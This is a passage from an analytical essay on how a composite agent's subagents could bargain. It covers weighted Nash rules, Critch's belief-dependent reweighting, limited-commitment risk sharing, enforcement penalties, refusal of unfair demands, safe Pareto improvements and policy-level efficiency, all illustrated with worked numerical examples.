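| Real fallbacks, when a fight would leave each at −50 | 83.3 | 16.7 |

If the zero points follow the real fallbacks, a subagent again gains 1 − wᵢ for each unit it adds to its own fallback, so subagents with low weights gain the most. A subagent with a weight of 1% would gain 0.99 per unit. A small weight therefore does little to limit a subagent's share if it can build a good fallback, and gives it a strong reason to build one.

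The last row shows the opposite danger, that making a fight equally terrible for both subagents helps the larger one. This enlarges the surplus, and the larger subagent takes two thirds of it. With equal weights, the same change would leave the shares at 50 each.

*Unpacking geometric rationality* sets each subagent's zero point at its best alternative to an agreement. This restores the standard incentives and leaves open what happens if subagents threaten each other. Garrabrant prefers to apply the rule to things with a natural zero, such as dollars. The post objects that a stock of dollars can shrink without falling below zero. For subagents that already own something, zero may poorly represent what they would have without a deal.

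The zero points also cannot be too high. If an option leaves two equally weighted subagents 10 units below their zero points, the product of the two losses is positive, so the option scores the same as one that leaves both 10 units above. The rule must therefore exclude any option that puts a subagent below its zero point, and if this excludes every option, the rule cannot recommend one. Choosing zero points that are safe from threats and that every subagent can exceed raises all the difficulties of choosing a baseline again.

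### Putting the weights into the starting point

Kaczmarek and colleagues use proportions differently, treating each moral theory as the owner of a share of a person's resources equal to her credence in it. If the theories don't make a deal, each spends its own share as it recommends. That outcome is the disagreement point from which the theories bargain under Nash's rule with equal weights. The credences affect the deal only by setting what each theory starts with.

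They illustrate this with Jane, who is torn between giving her fortune to a deworming charity and to local soup kitchens. Suppose she has 60% credence in a theory on which deworming does five times as much good per dollar, and 40% in one on which soup kitchens do. Maximising the credence-weighted average of the two theories' scores sends everything to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues give deworming 60%, since neither theory can gain from a deal without the other losing. The geometric rule, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the zero point at no donation, gives deworming 65% rather than 60% because each theory assigns some value to the other's preferred charity.

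The two methods differ more when a deal increases the total to be divided. Suppose the theories can turn 100 units into 160 by cooperating, and can divide the 160 as they like. The geometric rule gives them 96 and 64. Under ownership with equal bargaining weights, each theory adds half of the 60 new units to what it owned, for totals of 90 and 70. The smaller theory gets more under ownership because it is as necessary to the deal as the larger one.

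Ownership resists threats as long as a theory can't increase its share by becoming stronger. This condition seems to hold for moral theories, since the credences belong to the person. It is less secure for the parts of a person, because no outside authority will return hours that the play part takes from the work part. Kaczmarek and colleagues model their scheme on markets with well-defined property rights, which an agent without them would first have to create.

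### Weights that move with predictions

The weights have been fixed so far, but Critch (2017) proves in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that they must change over time if the parties disagree about the facts and want an efficient policy. His parties are people, companies or states that commission a machine to act for them, but the theorem covers anything that follows a single policy on behalf of several parties.

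*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If they agree in advance to split it, each gets 20. If they agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second agreement, but no fixed weights can produce it. With nearly equal weights, the agent would always split the cake, and with very unequal weights it would always give the whole cake to the same person.

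To get the better result, the agent has to change the weights when it sees the cake. Let Pᵢ be the probability that party i's beliefs gave to everything the agent has observed so far, given the actions the agent took. Let Eᵢ be the utility that party i, by its own beliefs, expects from a possible action. At each step, the agent chooses the action that maximises

w₁P₁E₁ + w₂P₂E₂.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes their weights to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it scores 20. If half a cake were worth more than 27 to each of them, the agent would split it, and beforehand both would also prefer splitting to the bet.

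Critch proves the theorem in two steps. First, he shows that if the agent can choose between policies at random, every efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities at the outset. Second, he treats the starting weights as the agent's probabilities in an imaginary gamble. Either the world works as Alice believes and only her utility matters, or it works as Bob believes and only his does. The best policy for that gamble updates the two probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence. When the parties have the same beliefs, the evidence doesn't change the weights, which gives Harsanyi's fixed weights as a special case. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, later implemented a simple agent of this kind and studied its behaviour in a simple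 environment.

Kelly bettors redistribute money by the same formula. Beygelzimer and colleagues study a market in which every bettor uses the Kelly strategy and takes the odds as given. The market's probability for an event equals the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. If the event happens, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by its own probability for the event divided by the market's. In one simulation, 100 bettors started with equal wealth and never changed their beliefs. The market as a whole still updated correctly. After an event had occurred in 10 of 15 rounds, most of the money belonged to bettors who had put its probability near two thirds.

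Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, therefore reads Critch's theorem as saying that the parties Kelly bet their influence. He finds this puzzling because influence doesn't work like money. A small change in a party's weight usually doesn't affect what the agent does, but a change that crosses a tipping point can reverse a decision. A selfish party seems to have good reason to consider those tipping points when betting, yet the formula ignores them. Demski's first answer was that the parties bet for the common good. But selfish parties could also agree to the cake bet, since each expects to gain from it. Small bets that never reach a tipping point don't harm Bob, and his remaining influence after a red cake reflects how badly he was willing to be treated in a case he thought unlikely.

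### Influence as a new source of leverage

Reweighting does not by itself reward a party for strengthening its fallback, because the parties' real fallbacks don't appear in Critch's formula. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, though, so fallbacks can still matter before the agent starts work. Even a policy that maximises one party's utility and ignores the other's is efficient. Critch notes that an efficient policy may leave a party with less than its best alternative to an agreement, and that a party might exaggerate this alternative to obtain a higher starting weight. If the parties settle the starting weights by ordinary bargaining, a party gains at that stage by strengthening its fallback.

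Subagents can also gain influence quickly by predicting well, without arming themselves. If every cake comes with the same disagreement, three red cakes in a row turn equal weights into a ratio of 729 to one in Alice's favour. A party that assigned zero probability to something that then happens loses all its influence permanently. Alice's added influence serves her tastes as well as her beliefs, although being right about the colour of cakes has no bearing on how much her tastes should count.

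Competing for this influence can waste effort in the same way as arming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two subagents own 50 units each and Kelly bet against each other on an event both consider a toss-up. Either can spend 5 units of effort to get a tip that is right 90% of the time. If only one gets the tip, it expects to end up with about 59.5 units, or 54.5 after subtracting the effort, and its rival expects 40.5. If both get the same tip, they agree, so there is no bet and each ends up with 45 after subtracting the effort. Each subagent does better by getting the tip, whatever the other does, but if neither got it, each would keep 50.

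This is less worrying than arming, partly because accurate forecasts are often useful to the composite agent, whereas a weapon that only shifts the odds in a fight is not. Also, a subagent that knew its rival had a tip could refuse to bet or revise its own beliefs. Critch's theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already updated on them as much as they want to. He suggests that a party with useful private information might instead trade it for a higher weight. The tip therefore helps most against a rival that is unaware of it or too confident to care. Such rivals may be common. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online forecasting contest in which a plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

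A composite agent could slow shifts in influence by letting subagents stake only part of their influence, as cautious gamblers do with money. Their weights would then move less than Critch's theorem requires, and they would miss some bets that they all wanted.

A subagent that can bring about the events it bets on has a more direct advantage. Critch's formula scores predictions given the agent's actions, so a party can't earn credit just by guessing what the agent will do, but it can still act on the world separately. The play part could predict that she will be tired on Saturday and then keep her up on Friday night. Critch and Russell acknowledge that real principals keep acting in the same environment as their agent, and leave this for future work. To prevent this, a composite agent would need to settle bets only on events that its subagents cannot influence, such as the weather.

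The subagents must also honour the bets they lose. Bob accepted the cake agreement because he expected 27 from it, but if the cake is red he gets nothing and would do better to ignore the agreement and fight for a slice. Critch and Russell say making such bets explicit could lead to more successful negotiations, provided the parties remain willing to keep the contract after the bets are settled.

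## Whether the rules hold when a subagent could do better by leaving

A rule that ignores the subagents' fallbacks may give one of them less than it could get on its own. The agreement is then unstable, because it violates that subagent's *participation constraint*, the condition that each subagent gets at least what it could get by leaving. Let oᵢ be what subagent i could get by leaving, and m the penalty it would suffer for doing so. The constraint is

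xᵢ ≥ oᵢ − m.

When there is a surplus, the standard rule always gives each subagent its real fallback plus part of the surplus, so none could do better by leaving. Threat-insensitive rules often give at least one subagent less than its real fallback, so it would do better by leaving.

### What keeps an even split in place

If the pot in the arming example is always split evenly, neither subagent gains by arming as long as both keep to the agreement. But a subagent that spends one unit on arms while its rival is unarmed can leave the agreement, win the fight and take 80, leaving it with 79 instead of 50. Its rival can do the same, so each may arm just because it fears the other will.

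Let W be what a fight leaves for the winner and m be the penalty. Because the spending on arms can be tiny, W − m must be at most 50, each subagent's share under the even split, for neither to be tempted to leave. Without a penalty, the even split therefore holds only if a fight would destroy at least half the pot. If W is 80, the penalty must be at least 30.

Arms kept for defence could replace the penalty. Suppose each subagent keeps 5 units. An attacker does best to raise its arms to 15, which gives it a three-quarters chance of winning 80. It nets an average of 60 − 15 = 45, the same as it would net by keeping to the even split with 5 units of arms. Each subagent then spends 5 on arms to keep the split stable, compared with 20 under the standard rule. But somebody would have to check the arms, because a subagent would rather keep 3 units, which is just enough to deter a rival that has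 5.

Without penalties, no threat-insensitive rule can keep both subagents from leaving in every case. If the fallbacks are 80 and 20, the only division of 100 that keeps both in is 80 and 20. If the fallbacks are swapped, the shares must be swapped too, so a rule that works in both cases has to respond to fallbacks. A rule can ignore fallbacks only while neither subagent's fallback exceeds its share.

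### Raising a share just enough

When a subagent wants to leave, a composite agent could offer it better terms for staying instead of punishing it. Economists study such arrangements in models of *limited commitment*, where parties can make an agreement but cannot bind themselves to keep it.

Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, considers two people with random incomes that always add up to one. The income is perishable, and both dislike risk, so they would like the lucky one to help the other in each period. Nobody can force them to. If either ever fails to pay, both live on their own incomes from then on. Let u be the utility of consumption, β the weight that each person puts on the next period compared with the present one, y the highest possible income, and V the expected value of living alone from any period onward. Sharing equally forever is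 self-enforcing if

u(½)/(1 − β) ≥ u(y) + βV.

The left side is the value of sharing forever, and the right side is the value of keeping a top income today and living on one's own income afterwards. Suppose that each person's income is one or zero with equal probability, and that utility is the square root of consumption. With β at 0.5, the left side is 1.41 and the right side is 1.5, so the person with the high income leaves. With β at 0.6, the left side is 1.77 and the right side is 1.75, so that person keeps sharing.

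The prospect of future cooperation therefore deters people from leaving, as a penalty would. It is a weaker deterrent when the division is unequal. Kocherlakota proves that, however patient the two people are, some fixed divisions fail even though both would do at least as well under them as alone, because the person with the small share would leave in a period of high income.

Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, work out the best arrangement when full sharing may be impossible. Households in their model can also face a direct penalty for breaking an agreement, such as a reprimand from the village council. The households' relative weights stay the same as long as neither would leave. When one would, its weight rises just enough to make it indifferent between staying and leaving. The weights then stay at the new level until a household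 would again leave. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, shows that the best arrangement in the long run is full sharing if the parties are patient enough and imperfect sharing if they are not.

Applied to a single bargain that starts from an even split of 100, this adjustment gives a subagent that is tempted to leave

xᵢ = oᵢ − m

whenever that is more than 50. Arming therefore pays again once oᵢ rises above 50 + m. Without a penalty, the threshold is 50, and the shares are the same as under the outside option principle. With a penalty of 20, a subagent gains only if it can get more than 70 by leaving, so one that is certain to win 80 raises its share to 60. With a penalty of 30, the threshold is 80, and arming never pays.

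In a series of bargains, the adjustment depends on how long a subagent's strength lasts and how many bargains remain. Suppose two subagents split 100 evenly every week, and one could get 70 this week by leaving but only 40 in each later week. With ten weeks left, leaving is worth 430 and staying is worth 500, so future cooperation is valuable enough to keep it in the agreement without a larger share. With only two weeks left, leaving is worth 110 and staying is worth 100. The agreement then has to give it another 10, perhaps by paying it 55 in each week, which raises its share even in the second week, when it could get only 40 elsewhere. If it could get 80 every week by leaving, it would reject an even split however many weeks remained.

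Real households seem to behave roughly this way. Ligon and colleagues tested their model on three Indian villages, where it fully explained how households' consumption responded to changes in income. It was worse at explaining differences in consumption between households, because wealthier households tended to consume less than it predicted.

Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply*, looked for the same pattern in couples in 15 European countries between 2005 and 2019. If spouses fix their weights for good when they marry, a later wage rise should not affect their bargaining power. If they renegotiate from scratch every period, only current wages should matter. Under limited commitment, past wages matter too, because an increase in weight persists. The data contradicted both of the first two theories in 11 countries. In the other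 four, the data were consistent with permanently fixed weights. Limited commitment survived the test everywhere, with Greece as a possible marginal exception. Failing to reject a theory is weaker than confirming it, and a wage rise usually has other purposes than winning arguments at home. Still, the results suggest that weights tend to follow strength when nobody enforces the original agreement. (In Critch's theorem, by contrast, weights follow successful predictions.)

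Chiappori and colleagues also point out that limits on commitment keep spouses from exploiting each other and offer a way out of a bad marriage. A large enough penalty for leaving could hold a subagent to any division, including one that leaves it with nothing. Freedom to leave can protect a party from a coerced bargain, as it protects the freed slaves in Gauthier's example. So a composite agent has a reason to make its penalties no larger than necessary to hold subagents to a fair rule.

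### Which divisions need the smallest penalties

Enforcement takes resources because somebody has to watch for violations and have a reason to punish them. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which division a society could sustain with the fewest resources. For example, two people might make a good worth a dollar, which either could steal before it is finished and sell for 60 cents. A norm against stealing holds if the penalty is at least 60 cents minus the smaller share, so an even split needs the smallest penalty, 10 cents.

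By the same reasoning, the arming example needs a penalty of 80 minus the smaller share. This is 30 for an even split, 40 for a 60–40 split, and 80 if a weighted sum gives one subagent the whole pot. Parties behind a veil of ignorance who care how hard the rules are to enforce therefore have another reason to prefer nearly equal shares.

Which division is easiest to sustain also depends on the kind of sanction. Tatur considers people who may value money differently and may try to grab any part of the pot. If every attempt has the same chance of ending cooperation for good, whatever its size, a cheat might as well try to take everything, so each person's temptation depends on how their share compares with the whole pot. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is then the easiest to sustain, because it gives both people the same fraction of what the whole pot would be worth to them. If the risk of a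 breakdown instead starts at zero and grows at an increasing rate with the size of the grab, the main temptation is to take slightly too much, and the Nash solution is the easiest to sustain. But if both people have the same attitude to risk, an even split is the only division that can be the unique easiest to sustain, whatever the sanction.

This holds only if both people find cheating equally easy. In another version of the theft example, stealing costs one person nothing and the other 5 cents. The cheapest division gives 52.5 cents to the better thief and 47.5 cents to the other. In general, the penalty is smallest when both parties are equally tempted to leave:

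o₁ − x₁ = o₂ − x₂.

This is also the condition for giving both parties the same gain over their fallbacks, so a composite agent that always minimised its penalties would end up using the standard rule with equal weights. To avoid rewarding strength, it has to accept penalties above the minimum whenever one subagent is stronger.

### When several subagents leave together

With three or more subagents, an agreement can fail because a group leaves together, even if no subagent would leave on its own. An outcome is *coalitionally stable* if no group could make all its members better off by leaving, and the set of such outcomes is the *core*. Treutlein shows that the Nash solution can lie outside the core, whether the disagreement point is an equilibrium or a set of threats.

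Sometimes no division is stable. Suppose three subagents split 90 evenly, but any two of them could leave with 70. Each pair gets only 60 under the agreement, so every pair would rather leave. Changing the shares doesn't help, because every pair would need at least 70. Each subagent belongs to two pairs, so the three shares would have to total at least 105. A penalty of 5 for each deserter would be enough to make the even split stable, since two subagents who leave and share the 70 equally gain only 5 each.

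Treutlein proves that a stable outcome always exists if each party's utility is a sum of separate contributions, one from each party's actions, and a departing group expects the remaining parties to choose whichever of their own efficient plans is worst for the group. If the group instead expects the others to play an equilibrium, there may be no stable outcome, as in the earlier game where two parties gain by cooperating at a third's expense. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the equilibrium as the disagreement point.

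Separate contributions are plausible for distant agents that each control their own resources, but the parts of one person all draw on the same hours and energy. Two of them can often take what the third would have used, in which case the theorem offers no guarantee.

Bold, in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing*, points out that models of limited commitment often let the whole group coordinate on an agreement but assume that a smaller group leaving it cannot. When Bold removes this assumption, a party on the point of leaving receives an amount that also depends on the current incomes of others in the same position, presumably because they could leave together. A subagent might therefore build up its strength to become a more attractive ally, even if it could never win a fight alone.

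### Refusing unfair terms

Subagents can also refuse a deal when another subagent demands more than a fair share. Always refusing would remove any gain from such a demand, but then even a small disagreement about what is fair would prevent a deal. A milder policy is to refuse just often enough to make the demand unprofitable.

Suppose two subagents divide 100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first considers 50 each to be fair, but the second demands 60. If the first accepts with probability p, the second expects 60p, which is less than 50 if p is below 5/6. The first therefore commits to accept with a probability just under 5/6. For a demand of 70, the probability is just under 5/7, and for 90 it is just under 5/9. If the second knows this policy, it does best to ask for 50.

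Refusal works less well when the demanding subagent has a good fallback. If its fallback is o, the first subagent has to choose p so that

60p + (1 − p)o < 50.

If the fallback is 40, as in the arming example before anyone arms, p has to be below one half. If it is 50 or more, no value of p works, because the demanding subagent gets at least as much when the other refuses as it would from a fair share. The policy can prevent exploitation among subagents that need the agreement, but it can't keep a subagent from leaving if it would rather leave.

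The policy also hurts the subagent that uses it. Accepting 40 with a probability of 5/6 gives it about 33 on average, about 7 less than it would get by always accepting. It will seldom lose this much if the policy deters greedy demands. But the other subagent may sincerely believe that 60 is fair and refuse to ask for less. That subagent then expects about 50 and the first about 33, so together they lose about 17 of the 100 on average, although neither is trying to exploit the other.

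Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) study this kind of conflict in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. In one of their games, two players get something only if they choose the same activity, and each prefers a different one. One activity gives the highest total payoff, the other is better for whichever player does worse, and tossing a coin between them maximises the product of the players' expected payoffs. A reasonable principle supports each of these three answers, but other demands have no such support. For example, if one option gives the players 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11, no impartial principle favours the second.

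Simple learning programs that were trained separately and then paired typically cooperated in games with only one cooperative outcome. In games with several such outcomes, cooperation fell slightly if both programs followed the same principle and sharply if they followed different ones. The size of the drop may not carry over to other agents, because these were small programs in toy games, but any two agents with incompatible principles face the same problem.

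Letting programs switch between several principles reduced the damage, because they then failed to coordinate only when they had no principle in common. But a flexible program that meets a rigid one ends up following the rigid one's principle, even if it would have preferred another, which gives a subagent a reason to appear rigid.

The rules that give the fallback less influence could easily lead to such disagreements. In the square-root example, the subagent that raised its fallback to a utility of 60 gets 88 units if the two split the surplus and 64 under equal sacrifice. If it insists on 88 and its rival considers 64 fair, the rival's policy is to accept with a probability just under 59%, so the talks would fail about two times in five.

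### Incompatible commitments

Subagents that refuse by chance can still reach agreement, but if they commit fully to different baselines, agreement may be impossible. In the Saturday example, measuring gains from the status quo gives the play part seven hours and the work part five, while a baseline of zero gives each six. If the play part commits to the status quo baseline and the work part to the zero baseline, they claim 13 hours in total when only 12 are available.

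The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, describes this danger in a research agenda. Two AIs might each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If verifying each other's commitments takes time, both could commit before either finds out what the other has done. They could instead promise to back down if their demands are incompatible. But each might stay firm because it expects the other to exploit that promise by demanding more.

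The agenda proposes *safe Pareto improvements*, an idea from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022). These are changes to the way parties bargain that make all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The parties don't have to agree on a fair division. Roughly, they make conflict less harmful but keep bargaining as if it were as harmful as before.

One method is a *renegotiation program*. Each party makes the demands it would have made anyway. If the demands conflict and both parties use such a program, each proposes a less destructive way to settle the conflict, and they adopt the proposals if they match. In the arming example, two subagents with incompatible demands could draw lots for the whole pot of 100, with the same odds as a fight. At even odds, each would expect 50 instead of 40.

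Another method is a *surrogate goal*. A party arranges to give in to threats against something unimportant exactly as often as it would to threats against what it cares about. Suppose the work part would concede as readily to a threat to tear up an old certificate as to a threat to keep her awake on Friday night. If the play part would lose less by tearing up the certificate, it will make that threat instead. If bargaining then fails, she loses the certificate rather than a night's sleep.

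Subagents can still gain from threats under either method. The agenda presents this as an advantage because nobody has to give up bargaining power to take part, but it is a drawback for a composite agent that wants to discourage arming. If the subagents in the arming example expect to draw lots for 100 instead of fighting for 80, they arm as heavily as they did when their weights matched their chances of winning, and each again nets 25. That is better than arming and fighting, but worse than settling under the standard rule.

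The agenda acknowledges a similar problem. Parties may demand more if they expect conflict to be less harmful, so others will take part in an improvement only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands. It is still unclear how to guarantee this. The parties may also prefer different improvements and fail to agree on one. DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) found conditions under which each party would choose to take part in the same improvement, but the agenda proposes relaxing or better understanding some of the assumptions.

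### Enforcement inside one agent

If the arming example needs a penalty of 30, something has to impose it. Courts can do this for firms and councils for villages, but the parts of a person have no obvious authority above them.

Guilt could be the penalty that keeps a subagent from leaving. Tatur allows the penalty to be the anxiety people feel after breaking a norm they have internalized. In his model, this anxiety may grow with the size of the violation, and it may be weaker in people whose share is small, since they can more easily justify taking extra. Guilt would then protect an even split better than a division that leaves one subagent with very little. A subagent could also gain as much by learning to excuse its violations as by strengthening its fallback position. Suppose the composite agent raises shares just enough to keep everyone in. A subagent that could take 80 by leaving would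 then get 50 if its guilt were 30, but 70 if it reduced its guilt to 10.

The need for future cooperation is probably a stronger safeguard. The parts of one person deal with each other every day and cannot move away, so a part that cheats can soon expect trouble from the others. This deters a subagent only if it will still need the others afterwards. A work part that gets her to sign a five-year contract with very long hours has much less reason to care whether the play part cooperates.

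She could also post a bond that she loses if she breaks the agreement. Ligon and colleagues note that being able to store wealth may make it easier for households to live alone, which weakens their agreements, but also lets them post such a bond. She could leave money with a friend, who keeps it if she works through her free hours. But the money belongs to all of her parts, so the play part would pay for the work part's offence. The bond works better if only the part it is meant to restrain cares about it.

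Finally, she could reduce what a part gains by leaving. If a fight left the winner with only 50, an even split would need no penalty. She could do this by making fights more destructive, but then any fight that did break out would harm her more. A waiting period before large decisions is safer. If she has to wait a month before signing a contract or buying a console, neither part can win much by surprise, and the other has time to respond.

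## Whether the rules are Pareto efficient

An agreement can waste part of what the subagents could have had, even if all of them stay in it. The composite agent may choose an outcome when another available one would be better for one subagent and no worse for the rest. It may follow a *policy*, a plan for every situation it might face, that gives all its subagents worse prospects than some other policy would. Or the subagents may hold back effort that would have made the pot larger. A rule can prevent one kind of waste and still cause another. In the arming example, the standard rule divides the whole pot of 100, so no other division would be better for both subagents, but they have already spent 40 on arms.

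### Efficient outcomes

An outcome that maximises a weighted sum of utilities is Pareto efficient if every weight is positive, because an option that raised one subagent's utility without lowering another's would have a higher sum. The same argument works for a weighted product of gains, wherever the designers put the zero points, provided that some option puts every subagent above its zero point. Fixing the disagreement point in advance therefore affects which outcome the composite agent chooses, but not whether that outcome is efficient.

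Rules that compare the subagents' gains directly can choose Pareto-inefficient divisions. Suppose two subagents with fallbacks of zero divide 100 units, and the first has no use for more than 40. Split-the-surplus gives each of them 40 and leaves 20 unused, because giving the second subagent those 20 would make the gains unequal. Maximin ranks this division equally with one that gives the first subagent 40 and the second 60. The Nash bargaining solution selects the division that uses all 100 units.

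Fixed shares of resources waste more, and proportional ownership is efficient only if the parts can trade. Suppose Saturday has six morning hours and six evening hours. The work part values a morning hour at 2 and an evening hour at 1, and the play part values them the other way round. If each part owns half of the morning and half of the evening, each gets 9. If they trade so that the work part has the whole morning and the play part has the whole evening, each gets 12.

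An outcome can also look efficient because the model leaves out better options. Suppose a composite agent can give its two subagents payoffs of (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4). The product rule chooses (4, 4), and neither of the other two options is better for both subagents. But tossing a coin between those two would give each subagent an expected payoff of 5.

Leaving out payments can lose much more value. In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a LessWrong post, Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for a cent, and Bob can exchange each for 10 million dollars. If they can only divide the tokens, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give them 50 tokens each, which leaves Alice with 50 cents and Bob with 500 million dollars. If Bob can also pay Alice, he can exchange all the tokens and give her half of the resulting billion dollars. When Alice and Bob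 both have enough money to pay for any change in the division, the frontier becomes a straight line, and both solutions maximise the total and split the surplus evenly.

Bob gets 500 million dollars either way, so the whole improvement goes to Alice and he has no reason to suggest it. He would have a reason if they measured their gains from the division they would reach without payments, because he would then get about 750 million dollars and she would get about 250 million. Commenters on the post also dispute the even split, and one argues that it gives Bob no credit for his better exchange rate. The author replies that both are equally necessary to the deal, but that Bob should first recover anything he paid to obtain that rate.

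The parts of one person usually share their money, so they need something else to compensate each other with. The post suggests that they could trade their weights in later decisions. A part that wants to play could give up this Saturday in return for more say next week. But a small change in weight often has no effect, as Demski observed about bets of influence.

### Efficient policies

Garrabrant defends a kind of policy that is irrational under expected utility theory. His example is a married couple choosing where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. He would like California much better than either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They will go to California if the offer comes.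 Since Bob will probably get what he wants, they plan to move to Atlanta if it doesn't.

The utilities below are invented to fit this story. The couple maximises the product of their expected utilities, with equal weights.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
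| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 17.6 |

The *independence axiom* rules out this pattern. It requires anyone who prefers Boston to Atlanta to still prefer it when the same chance of California is mixed into both. A weighted sum satisfies the axiom. With equal weights, Boston beats Atlanta by 6 to 4, and the plan with Boston beats the plan with Atlanta by 10.8 to 10.4. The product violates the axiom because Bob's good prospects in California make a further unit of utility for him count for less. With these utilities, the couple would plan on Boston if the chance of an offer were below one third, plan on Atlanta if it were above two thirds, and toss a weighted coin if it were in between.

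The usual argument for the axiom is that a trader could extract money from anyone who violates it. Suppose the couple chooses the plan with Atlanta, the offer doesn't come, and the trader then lets them switch to Boston for a penny. If they compared the two cities again at that point, they would pay, and would end up in Boston a penny poorer than if they had planned on it from the start. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse. They are updateless, so they keep to the policy they chose before the news, under which Bob accepted Atlanta in exchange for a good chance of California. He thinks that even if they never made a plan, they should follow the one they would have made.

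One commenter objects that an insurance contract would suit both Alice and Bob better. If the offer fell through, they would move to Boston and Bob would compensate Alice. If he can transfer 1.5 units of utility to her, Alice gets 3.5 instead of the 3 she would have had in Atlanta, and Bob gets 2.5 instead of 1. Garrabrant agrees that they should maximise the sum of their utilities if they can pay each other at a fixed rate, but he deliberately chose a decision too big for Bob to compensate Alice efficiently. With such payments, the couple could always pick the city with the higher total utility and use money to make the outcome fair, so they would no longer violate the axiom. The case for violating it is therefore strongest for subagents that have no good way to pay each other.

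Another commenter would keep the axiom by treating Atlanta after a missed offer as a different outcome from Atlanta when no offer was ever possible. The couple could then value the two differently without inconsistency. But their plan depends on how likely the offer was, so they would need new utilities for each probability.

Garrabrant's defence and efficiency both require the couple to keep to their policy. In *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, Gustafsson (2022) examines a view that adds up people's expected well-being, giving more weight to gains for those whose expected well-being is lower. The geometric rule has the same form, because it adds up logarithms of expected utilities.

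A numerical example illustrates Gustafsson's argument. Suppose a fair coin toss determines which of two subagents would gain from an unequal option. After the toss, the composite agent can give both subagents 10, or give that subagent 15 and the other 6. The product rule selects 10 each, because 10 × 10 = 100 and 15 × 6 = 90. But if the agent always took the unequal option, each subagent would expect 10.5 before the toss, so following the product rule after the toss gives both worse prospects. (If the agent can also randomise between the two options after the toss, each subagent expects 10.125 under the rule, which is still less than 10.5.) Gustafsson shows that every view of this form has such cases. A sum with equal weights avoids the problem here, because it ranks the unequal option higher both before and after the toss.

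The composite agent can avoid the loss by choosing its policy before the toss and keeping to it. Gustafsson doubts that this repair is satisfactory, because any starting point for the policy looks arbitrary when one could have started earlier. If each person dated the policy from their own first choice, and one person decided after heads while another decided after tails, both would choose 10 each and the loss would return. Starting at the beginning of time doesn't help either, since people who might never have existed may have had no expected well-being then. The repair also gives up the motivation for the view, because after the toss the composite agent knowingly makes one subagent worse off than the other for a slightly larger total.

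Choosing a starting point is easier for a composite agent than for a moral theory that covers everyone, because the agent can use its own founding date, although some of its subagents may not exist yet. Keeping to the policy is harder, because a subagent that gets 6 after losing the toss knows it could have had 10, and it can no longer benefit from what would have happened if it had won.

### Bargaining once or case by case

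A policy covers many situations, so bargaining over policies can leave everyone better off even without uncertainty. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who gives equal credence to two moral theories and faces two unrelated choices. She can either kill one person or let two die, and she can donate a million dollars either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. A utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. A common-sense theory slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes killing.

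| Jenny's combined choice | Value to the utilitarian theory | Value to the common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over each choice separately, the Nash solution has Jenny toss a fair coin each time. All four combinations are then equally likely, so the expected value to each theory is 0. If they bargain over both choices together, each concedes the choice that matters less to it. Jenny then lets the two die and funds the extinction work, which is worth 9 to each theory.

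Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count it as a problem for the Nash approach that its verdicts depend on how decisions are grouped into bargains. Nobody can bargain over a whole life's decisions at once, and no way of grouping them into smaller bargains is privileged. A weighted sum gives the same verdicts under any grouping, as long as each theory treats the issues as separable. A composite agent that bargains can at least put choices with very different stakes for its subagents into the same bargain, since those offer the most to trade.

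One large bargain can also treat a subagent badly if the designers draw its boundaries wrongly. Garrabrant returns to the person who is two thirds world-saver and one third gamer, and supposes she might be in any of five types of world. An hour of saving the world does twice as much good in type 2 as in type 1, three times as much in type 3, and so on. The table compares three ways of bargaining, with totals over one world of each type.

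| How the parts bargain | Share of her time spent saving the world, types 1 to 5 | Good done | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately in each world | 2/3 in every type | 10 | 1.67 |
| Once, with a single gaming part | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Once, with a gaming part for each type | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 10 | 2.28 |

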